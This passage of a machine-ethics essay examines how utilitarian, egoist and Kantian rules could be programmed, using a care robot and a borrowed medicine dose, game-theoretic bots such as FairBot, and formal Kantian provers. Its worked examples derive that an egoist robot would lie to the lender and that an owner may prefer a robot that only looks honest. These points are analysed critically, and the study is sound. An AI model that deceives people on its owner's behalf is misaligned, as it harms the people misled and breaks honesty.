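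In Berreby and colleagues' program, the verdict on an action depends on which other actions the designer puts under the same rule. The program adds up the weights of all the actions under a rule and forbids them all if the total is negative. Berreby and colleagues put the three treatments under one rule about giving uncertain cures. When the good is defined as being helpful, the total is −5 + 5 + 20 = 20, so the program permits all three, including Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. The program would forbid Alpha if it had a rule to itself.

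This test is also weaker than the one most rule utilitarians have in mind. In the version the University of San Diego sets out, a correct rule has to do better than any other rule people could adopt, while Berreby and colleagues' program only checks that a rule does more good than harm. The table for the borrowed dose covers only three people on one afternoon. To run the full test, a designer would need to know what happens when everyone returns borrowed medicine, when everyone keeps it and when everyone gives it to whoever is most ill.

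## How is egoism turned into a rule, and whose interest does it serve?

An egoist rule needs far less information, because it drops the sum over people and keeps one person's utilities:

$$\text{permitted actions} = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a)\, u_e(o)$$

Here $e$ is the ego, the one individual whose interest counts. If Ada is the ego in the borrowed dose example, the robot uses only her column of the table. Returning the dose scores 0, keeping it scores 6 and giving it away scores 1, so the robot must keep Ben's medicine and tell him it was lost. Doubling Ada's scale changes the scores to 0, 12 and 2 but doesn't change the answer. An egoist program never has to compare one person's utility with another's, which is the hardest part of programming a utilitarian one.

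Berreby and colleagues describe utilitarianism and ethical egoism as two strands of consequentialism that differ on what the good is. A designer using their framework would therefore only have to replace the definition of the good to turn a utilitarian rule into an egoist one.

Egoism also fits some ordinary moral judgements better than utilitarianism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism notes that it lets a person keep a job even if someone else would benefit slightly more from it. Suppose the dose belonged to Ada, and was worth 6 to her and 7 to Cleo. A utilitarian robot would give it to Cleo, while an egoist one would leave it with Ada. I think other people besides Ada would prefer the egoist robot's choice.

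### Rewards and interests

The egoist formula has the same form as the objective of any reward-maximising program, but not all such programs are egoists. A reward is a number that a designer has chosen to maximise, and it need not represent anyone's interest. A vacuum cleaner may maximise the dust it collects without benefiting from it. A robot with Cleo's column as its reward would give her the dose, and it would be odd to call that selfish. Jeremy also maximises a single number, which represents everybody's pleasure.

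Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. On the instrumental theory of rationality, people ought to do whatever best satisfies their preferences, which may include preferences about other people's welfare. If satisfying any preference counted as self-interest, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade would be as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it, since both do what they most want. A program is egoist in the moral theory's sense only if its reward measures the ego's welfare, which must itself be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts of welfare based on desires (most plausibly only desires about oneself), objective accounts based on goods such as knowledge or virtue, and hybrids of the two.

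Rautenbach and Keet imagine a chocolate-making robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of muffins. Their egoist robot bakes them because they satisfy the owner, at least in the short term. Their utilitarian robot refuses because of the cost of healthcare to society. But an egoist robot might well refuse too. A rational egoist considers the timing of a good irrelevant in itself, so a small pleasure now should give way to a larger one later. If the muffins benefit the owner by 2 today and harm the owner by 5 in a year, the total is −3 and the robot should not bake them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the later loss shrinks to about 1.4, and the robot bakes. An engineer who adds the discount factor for convenience therefore changes the moral theory unintentionally.

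### The machine, its owner or a firm

Under ethical egoism, each agent should act in its own interest, so on a literal reading a robot should act in the robot's interest. The borrowed dose example has no column for the robot's welfare. If that welfare is 0 whatever happens, all three actions tie and the rule permits all of them, so literal egoism gives no guidance to a robot without interests. Adding a column would require a view about what is good for a robot, such as a full battery or not being switched off, and few customers would buy a care robot that put those first.

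Designers therefore have the machine pursue someone else's interest instead of its own. Rautenbach and Keet describe a care robot that reasons on behalf of Mia, an injured alcoholic who asks it for more drink, and a smart home that reasons on behalf of a whole family after detecting the teenage daughter smoking marijuana. The daughter and her parents may want opposite things, so the program needs weights for combining their interests, which brings back the comparison of utilities that egoism had avoided.

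A firm's interest is harder still to define, since a firm has no pleasures or pains. In another of Rautenbach and Keet's cases, a rail company's control system can divert a runaway train from five people towards one worker. They borrow a definition of the company's interest from business accounting: social welfare, environmental protection and continued profit. The egoist system diverts the train because five deaths would bring worse publicity than one. This definition makes the company look better than egoism alone would, because including social welfare already brings other people's interests into the calculation. A designer who included only profit could get a different answer where deaths would attract little publicity.

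### Acting for someone else

A robot that maximises Ada's utility is completely devoted to another individual, so it is not an egoist. The general doctrine behind its rule is that each machine $m$ ought to maximise $u_{o(m)}$, the utility of its owner $o(m)$, whereas egoism is the doctrine that each agent $i$ ought to maximise its own utility, $u_i$. The two doctrines give the same verdicts when Ada and her robot face the same choice, but they need different justifications.

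The argument from motivation holds that people can pursue only their own welfare, so there would be no point in a morality that required anything else. This argument is weak even for people, because its premise, psychological egoism, seems to be false. It has no force for a machine, because a designer can build one to pursue Cleo's welfare as easily as Ada's.

Another complaint is that egoism is arbitrary. Someone who maximised only the welfare of blue-eyed people would owe us an explanation, and so, apparently, does someone who maximises the welfare of one person. Sidgwick replied that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", so that I am concerned with my own existence in a way that I am not concerned with yours. Ada can give this reply, whatever its merits, but her robot can't, because Ada is a different individual from the robot. It would need a reason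 more like a lawyer's or a nurse's, for instance that Ada has hired it and relies on it. Such reasons usually come with limits, such as the rule that a lawyer may not forge evidence for a client. The egoist formula has no such limits, so it would not stop a robot from lying to Ben.

Machines that serve their owners also differ from egoist machines in practice. Two robots that both serve Ada have the same goal and no reason to cheat each other, while two egoists could always have a reason to. If each machine serves its owner, Cleo, who has no robot, has to look after her own interests against everyone else's machines, whereas in a world of egoists everyone has at least one agent on their side.

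### Enlightened self-interest

Defenders of egoism often argue that it is less ruthless than it looks. Everyone needs other people's cooperation, and people stop cooperating with those who lie and break promises. An egoist who considers the long term will therefore act much like an ordinary decent person.

In the borrowed dose example, suppose that Ben discovers the lie with probability $p$, and that Ada then loses future loans worth 8 to her. Keeping the dose is now worth $6 - 8p$, while giving it to Cleo is still worth 1, so the robot lies if $p$ is below 0.625 and gives Cleo the dose if $p$ is above it. At $p = 0.5$, for example, keeping the dose is still worth 2, so the robot lies despite an even chance of being caught.

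Above the threshold the robot tells the truth, but it isn't honest in the ordinary sense, because it gives away medicine that Ada promised to return. Returning the medicine scores 0 and is not the best option at any value of $p$, assuming Ben keeps lending to someone who openly gave his medicine to a third person. If he stops with probability $q$, giving it away scores $1 - 8q$, which is negative when $q$ exceeds 0.125. So the robot returns the medicine only when $p$ is above 0.75 and $q$ is above 0.125. If Ada is about to move abroad and will never borrow from Ben again, the 8 becomes 0, and the robot keeps the dose even if Ben is certain to find out.

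The cooperation argument recovers some ordinary duties, but only towards people who can help or retaliate. The duty to save a drowning stranger doesn't depend on whether the stranger could return the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument can't justify very large sacrifices, because a person who dies for others can't be repaid later. The argument also gets priorities wrong, because an egoist might profit more from helping the local opera society than from contributing to famine relief.

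Egoists can also close the gap by changing what counts as Ada's interest. *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut, 1998) describes an ancient form of egoism on which a person's good consists largely or wholly in acting virtuously. If keeping her word is worth 7 to Ada, returning the dose scores higher than keeping it. But the 7 comes from a moral theory, not from anything Ada wants, and she would resent a robot that handed back her medicine and told her this was better for her.

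A more interesting reply is that egoists should give up egoism for selfish reasons, because perhaps people get the full benefits of cooperation only if they really care about others. The usual objection is that pretending to care is easier, since other people can rarely see one's true motives. This objection is much weaker for programs than for humans, because people can sometimes read a program's motives.

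### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of this problem is a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied in 1950 at the Rand Corporation. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or confess, which counts as defecting. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, gives these payoffs, with the row player's first and higher numbers meaning less time in prison:

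| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so two egoists both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Any payoffs in the same order (temptation above reward, reward above punishment, punishment above the "sucker's" payoff) produce the same problem.

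Ben's loan has this structure, but the moves happen in turn. Ben decides whether to lend, and then Ada's robot decides whether to return the dose. If Ben knows the robot will keep it, he won't lend, and Ada goes without the medicine even though both of them would have been happy for her to borrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) quotes David Hume's version, in which two farmers refuse to help each other with the harvest and both lose their corn.

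Repeating the game can give egoists a reason to cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. Cooperating throughout is worth $2/(1-\delta)$, while defecting at once is worth $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperating is at least as good if $\delta$ is ½ or more. This is enlightened self-interest again, and it has the same weakness. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

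### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that cooperation could be rational in a game played only once. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff, and therefore defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those who will cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everyone except those who cooperate without checking, so an egoist who could choose a disposition would choose to be a constrained maximiser.

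People are not transparent, though Gauthier thought them at least translucent. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that constrained maximisers always recognise each other but mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own with probability $m$, and that they make up a share $c$ of the population. On the payoffs above, a constrained maximiser expects $2c + (1-c)(1-m)$ and a straightforward one expects $1 + 2cm$. Being constrained pays if

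$$c > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

With $m = 0.1$, being constrained is advantageous if about 11% of the population is constrained. With $m = 1/3$, more than half must be constrained, and with $m = 1/2$, being constrained is never advantageous.

The calculation treats $c$ as given, but Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, $c$ depends on what they expect each other to choose, and a population of straightforward maximisers has no reason to change. It is also unclear why anyone should trust a constrained maximiser when the moment comes, since defecting would still bring it a higher payoff. Unlike a person, who can drop an intention, a program that nobody can alter during the game will do what its code specifies.

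### Danielson's programmed players

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson built players as computer programs and entered them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. He wrote them in PROLOG, a logic programming language, so that each player could read and run the other's code before moving. Each pair played a single game, because Danielson regarded cooperation in repeated games as a form of selfishness and wanted a test with no future gain.

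Programs that have to run their opponents before moving may never choose a move. If one player is written to copy its opponent and the opponent is written to do the opposite, each has to run the other first and both may loop for ever. A constrained maximiser that meets its own copy has a similar problem, because each cooperates only if the other does. Danielson wrote a working approximation, although it could not play coherently against every possible program.

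Gauthier's player, the conditional cooperator, cooperates even with those who would cooperate whatever it did. An egoist would consider this a waste, because it could defect against them and get 3. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which Gauthier had not recommended, cooperates only if its cooperation is needed to get the other player's. Philipps compares the two to merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains.

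The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports how these players fared against each other. With the payoffs above, the row player scores as follows:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
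| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both players that accept a constraint beat the plain egoist, the unconditional defector. The reciprocal cooperator's one-point lead over Gauthier's player comes entirely from exploiting the unconditional cooperator.

Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson replied that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators to survive, which gives defectors someone to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both, much as a farmer might kill the rabbits on his land to starve the foxes. Philipps finds this argument alarming when applied to real people, and compares it to getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He is right that the argument shows only which players survive. It doesn't settle the moral question of whether a society should want those players.

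Philipps also doubts that the reciprocal cooperator is more rational. If two of them follow their rule strictly, they reach a stalemate, because each would exploit the other if the other cooperated first. He proposes that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what they should do. He also points out that the results depend on the game. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so it is better to give way to someone who will not swerve. A bully who gives way only to players who won't does well in Chicken, but the same behaviour would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

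### Programs that prove things about each other

Later researchers replaced running the opponent's code with proving theorems about it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided its proof system proves only true statements. The outcome when two FairBots meet is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

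Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. Let $A$ be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of $A$, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making $A$ true. The proof system can itself prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $A$ is provable, then $A$" can also prove $A$, so both FairBots find the proof they need.

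FairBot, like Gauthier's player, cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and offer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits the unconditional cooperator, so it closely resembles Danielson's monster. They defend this by comparison with a cold virus, which can be described as an unconditional cooperator because it could mutate into something worse and doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting their friends. The argument seems reasonable for viruses but doesn't help much with people. As Barasz and colleagues concede in a footnote, enough concern for the virus would change the payoffs, and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

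Barasz and colleagues admit that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that the proofs might take far too long to find. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since checked results of this kind by machine and extended the theory to programs with only partial information about each other, finding that more transparency produces more cooperation. (Other researchers train learning systems on selfish or moral rewards in such games.)

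Ada therefore has a selfish reason to buy a robot that is not an egoist on her behalf. If Ben can read its code, a robot that provably returns what it borrows will get her loans that an egoist robot would not. Ada is then an egoist in choosing the robot, but the robot follows a different rule. If Ben can't read the code, she does better with a robot that merely looks honest.

### Medlin's charge of inconsistency

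Some philosophers think egoism fails regardless of how it performs in games. Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist can't consistently hold that *everyone* ought to pursue their own interest. An egoist who teaches this expresses a wish to come out on top and a wish that Tom, Dick and Harry each come out on top, and these wishes can't all come true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar charge with the example of a hockey game. A and B would each benefit from going, but only one seat is left. Egoism seems to recommend that both take it, which is impossible. The egoist can reply that the theory recommends to A that A go and to B that B go, without ranking the outcome in which both go. A also doesn't have to want B to succeed, just as a chess player can think that the opponent ought to move a rook and still hope that the opponent doesn't see the move.

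The reply also works in a program, as long as the programmer keeps track of who has each obligation. Standard Deontic Logic has a single operator $OB$, so the system derives a contradiction if a designer writes that A ought to have the seat, that B ought to have it, and that only one of them can. With separate operators $OB_A$ and $OB_B$, there is no contradiction, and two robots that follow these obligations race for the seat.

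The remaining part of Medlin's charge concerns publicity. An egoist has little reason to teach egoism to others, who might then act on it in ways that harm the egoist. This may mean that egoism is not a *moral* theory, and the encyclopedia suggests that egoists would do better to defend it as a theory of what a person has most reason to do. A robot manufacturer, by contrast, does program everyone's machine to serve only its owner's interest. This need not be inconsistent, because the manufacturer's own aim may be to sell robots to both A and B.

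### Parfit's argument from collective self-defeat

Derek Parfit made a different complaint in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that egoism is directly collectively self-defeating. A theory is self-defeating in this way if, when everyone follows it successfully, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Egoism gives each person the aim of doing well for themselves, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma two players who follow it get 1 each, while two who ignore it get 2 each.

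An egoist can answer that nobody in the game is choosing for both players. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the egoist rule gives each the correct choice. The egoist can also advise both to support a contract with penalties, which would change the payoffs. Parfit accepted that collective self-defeat doesn't refute egoism as a theory of individual rationality. But he thought it a serious failure in a moral theory, which a group is supposed to be able to live by.

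Replacing self-interest with loyalty doesn't avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma notes that players who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, can all end up worse off by the standard of those goals. Parfit's example was of parents who each put their own child first and left all the children worse off. If Ada's robot and Ben's robot play the game above for their owners, each defects because it is programmed to serve its owner rather than itself, and Ada and Ben get 1 each.

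## Can Kant's universal law test be run as a consistency check?

Parfit complained that egoism works badly when everyone follows it. Kant's universal law test applies a similar check to every maxim before anyone acts on it. The test appeals to programmers because it seems to need no utilities. A program only has to look for a contradiction, which computers are good at.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the test in four steps, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls:

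1. State the maxim in the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E".
2. Turn the maxim into a law of nature, under which everyone in C does A to achieve E.
3. Check whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law. If it isn't, there is a contradiction in conception.
4. Check whether a rational agent could will to act on the maxim in that world. If not, there is a contradiction in the will.

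A maxim that passes every step is permissible. One that fails the third step violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions to suit the agent's wishes. One that fails the fourth violates an imperfect duty, which the agent must act on sometimes and to some extent.

### The lying promise

Kant's model case is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. His maxim is consistent by itself, and some people live by it. The contradiction appears only when he combines the maxim with the corresponding law of nature, under which everyone in need makes such promises. Everyone would then know about the practice, and lenders would stop accepting the promises. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) quotes Kant's remark that a lender "would only laugh at any such assertion as vain pretense". The contradiction is that the man's plan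 requires lenders to believe him, and under this law none would.

Kant's example for the fourth step is someone who lives for enjoyment and develops none of his talents. A world where everyone did this would be primitive but conceivable. Kant argued that a rational being wills the development of all its talents. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this unconvincing because nobody has time to develop them all, and it rebuilds the argument from the weaker premises that everyone wills their own happiness and that whoever wills an end wills the necessary means to it. Since anyone's happiness depends on other people's talents, such as those of piano makers and farmers, nobody can rationally will a world where nobody develops their talents.

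Imperfect duties fit badly into a decision rule, which lists the permitted actions for a single occasion. A robot that returns Ben's dose doesn't help Cleo, but it violates the duty to help others only if it never helps anyone. To check this, a program would have to examine the robot's whole policy.

### Logical, teleological and practical contradictions

A programmer also has to decide what counts as a contradiction. Korsgaard finds language in Kant that supports three readings, and thinks Kant may not have noticed that they differ.

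On the logical reading, a maxim fails if its universal adoption would make the action itself impossible. The practice of promising exists only while people generally keep to its rules, so if everyone in need broke them, no one could make a false promise to repay. Korsgaard calls actions of this type conventional. Killing is a natural action, which remains possible however many people do it. Her example is a mother who kills children that cry at night so that she can sleep. A world in which all mothers did this is horrible but conceivable, so the logical reading does not rule it out. One of Kant's defenders leaves a similar case to the fourth step, but that step yields only a duty not to kill children "sometimes and to some extent", which is clearly not strong enough.

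On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it goes against a natural purpose, or if it could not be a law in a system where all purposes harmonise. A program would need a list of natural purposes, which is probably why programmers have preferred other readings.

Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. The lying promise fails because it would no longer get the man any money. This reading can also cover some natural actions, since an action can stop achieving its purpose while remaining possible. It is easier to encode, because a program can represent an action, a goal and a causal link between them.

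### Why a bare consistency test is nearly empty

In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) considers a machine that sorts actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He warns that such a test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

In the borrowed dose example, suppose the robot's maxim is to tell a lender that a loan was lost whenever Ada gains by it. Let the universal law $L$ be that every borrower who would gain from this lie tells it, and let the purpose $K$ be that the lie lets Ada keep the dose without a dispute. Let $B$ mean that Ben believes the robot. $L$ and $K$ are logically consistent, so a bare test permits the lie. It would forbid only self-contradictory maxims, such as "keep the dose and return it".

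To get Kant's verdict, somebody has to add two facts:

$$L \to \neg B \qquad\qquad K \to B$$

The program finds a contradiction once it has two more rules: if everyone tells this lie, Ben won't believe it, and the lie works only if he does. $L$ then implies that Ben doesn't believe the robot, and $K$ implies that he does. Powers calls such additions "buttressing" rules. The verdict depends on the first rule, which is a claim about how lenders behave.

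Another difficulty is that new facts may require the program to withdraw a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never removes one. Suppose the robot learns that lenders in Ada's town never hear what other borrowers say. Ben then has no reason to become suspicious, so the program should withdraw its conclusion. Reasoning that allows this is called non-monotonic, and one way to get it is to treat $L \to \neg B$ as a default that holds unless there is information to the contrary. Whether this fact should count is debatable, because the maxim is a law of nature in Kant's imagined world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia assumes that people there would know about it. The programmer has to decide which facts about Ada's town carry over into that world.

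Permissions are non-monotonic even without a special logic. The test permits any maxim that produces no contradiction, so a program that hasn't yet learned $L \to \neg B$ permits the lie and later has to forbid it. (In a rich enough logic, no program can always determine whether a contradiction exists.)

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) describes three views of how the categorical imperative works. The first is mere consistency, where the machine deduces actions from facts. The second is commonsense practical reasoning, which uses non-monotonic logic. The third is coherency, which resembles belief revision, or giving up some old beliefs to make room for a new one. On this third view, a machine would presumably adopt a maxim only if it could be made to fit with the maxims the machine already had.

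### The generalization principle

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim take a different approach, which uses the if-then rules that programmers already write. They call such a rule an action plan and write it $C \Rightarrow A$, where $C$ lists the agent's reasons and $A$ is the action. The arrow means that the agent takes the reasons to be sufficient for the action, not that the reasons logically imply it.

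Their example is a shopper who steals a watch for two reasons: he would like a new watch, and he can get away with taking one. According to their generalization principle, an agent must be able to believe rationally that these reasons are consistent with everyone who has them doing the same. In quantified modal logic, an action plan of agent $a$ is generalizable only if

$$\Diamond P\Big(C(a) \wedge A(a) \wedge \forall x\,\big(C(x) \Rightarrow A(x)\big)\Big)$$

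The part in large brackets describes a situation in which $a$ has the reasons and acts on them, and everyone else follows the same plan. $P$ means that this situation is physically possible, and $\Diamond$ means that it isn't irrational to believe this is possible. If everyone stole watches whenever they could get away with it, the shop would put them under glass and install a security system. The second reason would then no longer hold, so the plan fails.

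The formula has no separate place for a purpose, so the result depends on which reasons the designer lists. Suppose the robot's only listed reason for lying to Ben is that Ada would gain. She would still gain by keeping the dose if every borrower lied, so the plan passes the test. Hooker and Kim can reply that the list is incomplete. They require the reasons to be jointly sufficient and individually necessary, and the robot presumably wouldn't lie if Ben weren't going to believe it. With "the lender will believe me" on the list, the plan fails.

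Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer as the agent and require the machine's rules to be ones that the programmer can ethically put into it. Sanwoolu likewise proposes testing the maxims that govern an AI system's actions without requiring the system to be a moral agent.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) get the facts from evidence. A designer puts a particular rule into the formula to produce a test proposition, which evidence can show to be true or false. For example, a rule might say that an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever this gets it to its destination sooner. The test proposition is that sirens could still speed up ambulances if all of them used sirens on every trip. If most drivers would then ignore the sirens, the proposition is false and the rule is unethical. For the theft, they suggest asking shop owners how they would respond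 if stealing became widespread. This deals with Powers's worry about emptiness, but the test is no longer much of a consistency check. Kim and colleagues use the notation of modal logic without defining a deductive system or a formal semantics, and people or a machine learning system have to judge whether the proposition is true.

The $P$ in the formula is also too weak. Even if everyone stole, a shop's cameras might fail one afternoon, so it is physically possible for the thief to get away with it, and the formula, read literally, permits the theft. Kim and colleagues don't read $P$ this literally for theft, but they do in a driving example, where they count it as possible to brake hard and avoid a collision from behind "even if this is improbable". A condition closer to "likely" would suit the theft better.

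People often ask Hooker how a logical principle can handle exceptions. He replies in a position paper in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) that the principle applies to an action together with its rationale, so the rule's conditions already include the exceptions. For example, "Use the siren in an emergency" and "use the siren when late for a meeting" are separate rules with separate verdicts. Hooker concludes that non-monotonic logic is unnecessary because it accounts for a process of reasoning, while a test proposition only has to state the outcome.

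This is a good answer about exceptions, but Powers's problem also arises when the rule stays the same and the facts change. If a new survey found that drivers would always make way for sirens, the siren rule would pass after all. In Hooker's formula, $\Diamond$ stands for what it is rational to believe on the available evidence, and new evidence can overturn that belief. The reasoning is still non-monotonic, but the non-monotonic part now takes place outside the formula.

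### Singh's program in Isabelle/HOL

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) implements a version of the universal law test in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which the user defines a logic and the software searches for and checks proofs. The base logic is dyadic deontic logic, in which $O\{A|B\}$ means that $A$ is obligatory in context $B$. Other researchers had already implemented this logic in Isabelle, and Singh added about 100 lines, with the test as a new axiom.

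A maxim $M$ is a triple $(C, A, G)$ of circumstances, act and goal. Singh adopts Korsgaard's practical reading and builds it from these definitions, where $s$ is a person and $w$ a possible world:

$$\text{will}(M,s) \equiv C \to A(s) \qquad\quad \text{effective}(M,s) \equiv \big(\text{will}(M,s) \leftrightarrow G\big)$$

$$\text{not universalizable}(M,s) \equiv \forall w\,\Big[\big(\forall p\;\text{will}(M,p)\big) \to \neg\,\text{effective}(M,s)\Big]$$

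To will a maxim is to do its act whenever its circumstances hold. A maxim is effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills it. It is not universalizable if it is ineffective in every world where everyone wills it, and the axiom prohibits any such maxim. In a world where everyone wills the maxim, the agent does too, so the maxim is effective there exactly when its goal comes about. A maxim therefore passes if its goal comes about in even one of these worlds, and the program needs background facts to rule such worlds out.

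The axiom applies only to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal. For example, "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" is not well-formed. Singh found that the axiom was inconsistent without this restriction, which nobody seems to have noticed in the philosophical literature. Software that searches for counterexamples also confirmed that the axiom doesn't follow from the base logic, so the axiom is not redundant.

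The program proves that lying is wrong but joking isn't. Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. The main background fact is a convention of trust, under which nobody believes a given falsehood if everyone utters it. The lie's goal therefore fails when everyone acts on the maxim. A joke also involves a falsehood, but it can amuse people who don't believe it, so its maxim passes.

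Singh also tries the program on a famous problem for Kant, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard has argued that a lie is permissible here because the murderer hides his intentions and assumes that nobody knows them. Even if everyone lied to such people, he wouldn't expect a lie himself. Singh encodes this argument in three assumptions about belief, and the program proves that the lie is permissible, but the proof never uses those assumptions. According to a comment in the code, they are too weak to prohibit lying to a liar. The program reaches Korsgaard's verdict without her argument, because none of its assumptions rules out the lie. If it also had the convention of trust from the earlier proof, this would seem to be a lie like any other, since it protects the victim only if the murderer believes it.

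Killing is harder to rule out, because it is a natural action. Singh's argument against a mother killing noisy children so that she can sleep is that she can't sleep unless she is alive, and if all mothers did the same, her own mother might have killed her as a baby. But this argument also seems to forbid a woman from deciding to have no children so that she can sleep at night, because if all women did the same, she would never have been born.

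To measure how faithful the program is to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests. The software has to show, for example, that obligations never contradict each other, that an obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone, and that the system can prohibit both conventional and natural acts. Singh's version passes all eight. Moshe Kroy's earlier formalisation (1976), which centres on the idea that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, passes two. The base logic alone passes none. Singh checked the program against the tests while developing it, which makes these results less impressive than they sound. The results show that the program has the properties Singh wanted, but other Kantians might have chosen different ones.

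A human still has to supply the definition of a lie and the facts about trust, and to translate each real situation into a maxim. Singh's example is a military drone that could bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Its maxim might be to bomb a factory beside a hospital, in wartime, to end the war early. Someone must decide whether the maxim should mention the hospital, and Singh suggests that future systems might use heuristics or machine learning for this.

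### Olson's logic of willing

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also uses the practical reading but places the contradiction in the agent's will. A maxim has the form $For(\phi_1, \phi_2)$, meaning that the agent does $\phi_1$ in order to achieve $\phi_2$. The logic has operators for willing and causing, and a rational agent cannot will both a statement and its negation. In Olson's version of the lying promise, Karli falsely promises to repay Jan so that she will have money to travel. The proof goes as follows:

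1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone.
2. Somebody else also wants travel money, so she wills a world that contains at least one false promise.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so she wills a world where nobody believes them.
4. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so she wills that her promise doesn't get her the money.
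5. In acting on her maxim, she also wills that her promise does get her the money.

The fact in step 3 is much too strong. It implies that a single false promise anywhere would destroy everyone's trust, and Karli's own promise is false. The contradiction therefore follows from her maxim and the background facts without the universal law, even if nobody else lies. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional violations and that the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" can't express this, and proposes adding quantifiers such as "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most promises were false, Karli's lie would not destroy trust on its own, and the universal law would be needed to derive the contradiction.

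Olson's logic also distinguishes the two kinds of contradiction. In the promise case, Karli wills inconsistent things about whether her action causes her purpose, which is a contradiction in conception. If she instead never helps anyone so as to have more leisure, the contradiction is in the will, because it concerns something that all willing requires. Everyone needs help from others to stay alive, so if nobody helped anyone, Karli wouldn't be alive to will anything. Olson derives from this that Karli must help somebody, but the obligation has a strange form. Olson's definition of obligation reverses the action but keeps the purpose, so Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*, a motive Kant would not have thought much of.

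### Two descriptions of giving Cleo the dose

Each action in the borrowed dose needs a maxim, and giving has at least two reasonable candidates:

| Action | Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Return a loan when I promised to, in order to keep my word | Lenders get their property back and go on lending | Passes |
| Keep | Tell a lender a loan was lost whenever I gain by it | Lenders stop believing it, so the lie doesn't work | Fails |
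| Give | Break a promise when useful | Nobody lends on a promise, so there is no dose to give | Fails |
| Give | Use a loan to prevent serious harm, openly, when the lender loses little | Lenders know the risk and probably go on lending | Arguably passes |

Both descriptions of giving are true. The second passes the test only if lenders would accept the risk, which is an empirical question. It also fits the case only if Ben loses little. He gives up a dose worth 4 to him, which is a lot compared with nothing, but less than half of what Cleo gains. To decide whether that is "little", a designer has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which the test was supposed to avoid.

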